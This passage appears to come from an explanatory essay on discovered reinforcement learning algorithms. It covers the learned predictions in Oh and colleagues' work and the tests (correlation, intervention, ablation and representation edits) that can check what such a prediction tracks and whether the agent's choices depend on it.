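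In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) searched for an entire learning rule, including what the agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. The paper explains that this is hard because predictions affect the policy only indirectly, so the search gets little direct evidence about which ones are worth making. Oh and colleagues report that the resulting rule includes its own alternative to value functions and a way to build earlier predictions from later ones. They developed the rule only on toy environments, but it also worked fairly well on Atari games.

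The successor to this work, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature*. It presents a learned rule that, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), outputs targets for both the agent's policy and its internal predictions. According to the same notes, the rule averaged 13.86 over the middle half of its Atari scores, higher than earlier hand-designed rules, and also worked on benchmarks that were new to it.

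In 2025, Oh and colleagues found that the predictions identified events a moderate time ahead. Their examples are large rewards and the future entropy of the policy, which is higher when the agent spreads its probability more evenly over actions. Someone listing cumulants for an Atari game would probably think of enemies and points, not of moments when the agent will be undecided. Yet "the agent will soon have no clear preference" is easy to understand and could be useful to someone deciding when to step in. This is the best case for learned questions, because the program found a quantity that people could name afterward.

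The label is still weaker than a definition. With a discovered cumulant, an observer can check the agent's answer by adding up the signal. Here a learned rule produces the training target, so matching the target doesn't show that the prediction is true of anything in the game. A prediction that tracks large rewards may also track other events that nobody compared it with. It is also unclear whether a different search would produce predictions of the same events. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, note a severe lack of comparison between methods for learning such rules.

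### Testing a prediction without a name

The easiest test is to record the prediction over many episodes and see which events follow its peaks. If a large reward usually comes within 20 steps of a peak, "large reward soon" is a plausible label. The observer should choose the label on some episodes and check it on others, since a search through hundreds of predictions and dozens of events will produce some matches by chance. It also helps to check whether the agent's value estimate tracks the event just as well, because if it does, the new prediction adds little. When the agent has a question network, the observer should examine the cumulants in the same way, but over whole sequences, because individual cumulants can cancel in the total.

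A good match between the prediction and the event shows only that they are correlated. The prediction may depend on something that accompanies the event, like the bell that rang with every coin. To test this, a researcher can silence the bell, leave the coin in place, and see whether the prediction still rises. This shows what the prediction responds to, provided that the edited scene resembles what the agent met in training, because an impossible screen might change the output for reasons that never arise in play.

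Neither test shows that the prediction helps the agent. An experimenter can test that by training new agents without the question and checking whether they learn more slowly. This test suits discovered questions especially well, because the outer gradient selected them for helping the agent learn. It may need many runs, and it can miss a useful question that has a near copy, since removing only one of the two might change nothing even if removing both would slow learning.

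Removing an answer from Veeriah and colleagues' agent after training can't change its actions, because the finished policy doesn't use the answers. The experimenter can instead change the representation that the answers and the policy share, but if an answer and the policy both change, that doesn't show that the policy depends on the answer. Suppose the representation is $(x_1, x_2)$, the answer is $x_1 + x_2$, and the agent's preference for left over right is $x_1$. Adding $(1, 1)$ to the representation raises the answer by 2 and the preference by 1. Adding $(1, -1)$ leaves the answer unchanged but still raises the preference by 1, because the preference depends only on $x_1$.

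Nath and colleagues' agent allows a more direct test, because its predictions are inputs to its action values. An experimenter could replace the prediction for the red goal with the value that prediction has when the agent is beside the goal, keep all the other inputs the same, and see whether the agent's next move changes. If it does, the agent's choice depends on that number. A separate test would be needed to check that the label "red goal" is correct, because the agent would respond in the same way whatever the number measured.
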